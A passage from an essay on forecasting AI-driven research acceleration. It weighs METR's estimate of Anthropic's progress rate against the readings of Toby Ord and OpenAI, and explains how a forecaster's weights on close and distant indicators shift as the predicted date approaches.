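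People who had expected much less also changed their minds. Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report had greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Anthropic then stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one. That statement is some confirmation, because crossing the threshold puts pressure on Anthropic to deliver costly security measures. But investors may like fast progress, and the company was again interpreting its own data.

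The philosopher Toby Ord reads the public scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. METR's own ratio for all developers together was also 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the faster estimate more seriously.

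Readers cannot judge that reply for themselves. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, includes METR's statement that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR disclosed this and has since tightened its rules, but it still needs the labs' permission to see anything.

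OpenAI's results give the best reason for caution. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, using a measure similar to METR's main public one and richer data than Anthropic allowed METR to publish. OpenAI's index has been rising about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's index for the whole field, though the two indexes differ slightly and the ratio is rough. If AI were already doubling progress at one leading lab, a rival with equally strong models should show a larger speedup.

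A forecaster asking when the field as a whole will speed up should therefore use something like 1.4 or 1.5. Someone asking when the first lab will build a Superhuman AI Researcher should pay more attention to the fastest lab, so METR's figure matters more for that question. In either case, the acceleration due to AI would be smaller than the total.

The size of the update does not by itself show overreaction. If someone revises beliefs consistently, the squared change in their expected date equals, on average, the variance that the evidence removes. A three-year move, like Lifland's, is ordinary for someone whose earlier forecast had a typical error of well over three years, as forecasts for the 2030s usually did, but it would be strange for someone who had been confident of 2030.

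Keeping about half of the update looks reasonable, which moves the date much earlier but leaves a substantial chance that nothing of the kind happens before 2029. Mowshowitz reaches a similar position by different reasoning. He thinks the updates go in the right direction and that many people should have made them months ago, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

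### How the weights should change as the outcome gets closer

The weight given to each quantity should change over time, because the errors in the forecasts shrink at different rates. Waiting a year does little to reduce the threshold error in a compute-based forecast, but it reduces the growth-rate error in an uplift-based forecast.

Suppose the distant quantity gives a date with a typical error of 3 years, however far away the outcome is. For the close quantity, misjudging the present value adds 0.4 years of error, and misjudging the growth rate adds 40% of the time left until the outcome while the record is short, or 20% once it is longer. If all these errors are independent, the close quantity should get the following weights.

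| Remaining wait | Short record | Longer record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 36% | 68% |
| 5 years | 68% | 89% |
| 2 years | 92% | 97% |
| 1 year | 97% | 98% |

Halving the error in the growth rate has the same effect as halving the wait. A forecaster in 2020 who expected transformative AI to be decades away was right to rely mostly on compute, since uplift had no record and any error in its growth rate would have compounded over those decades. A forecaster in late 2026 who expects an Automated Coder within two or three years should rely mostly on uplift, time horizons and direct measures of research progress. Someone who expects it in 2045 should still give compute a good deal of weight. Because the weights depend partly on the arrival date being forecast, a forecaster has to start from more than one guess at that date and check that the resulting forecast is consistent with the weights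 used.

Distant quantities are still useful even when they get little weight in the average, because they can show that the growth rate of a close quantity is about to change.

A quantity's weight should depend on how surprising its behavior is as well as how close it is to the outcome, so a close quantity that behaves as everyone predicted should hardly move a forecast. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), researchers asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold, and how particular results would change their answers. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert would give 20.5% and the median forecaster 18%, both higher than their initial estimates. Neither group would learn much from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many of them already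 expected that by 2027. The best models passed the human baseline on that benchmark during 2025.

Longer records also help only if the measurements stay comparable. Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of METR's November update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Uplift trials have already become less reliable because developers refuse to work without AI. If measurement keeps getting harder, each new year of data will add less information than the last, and forecasters should raise the weight on close quantities more slowly than the table implies.
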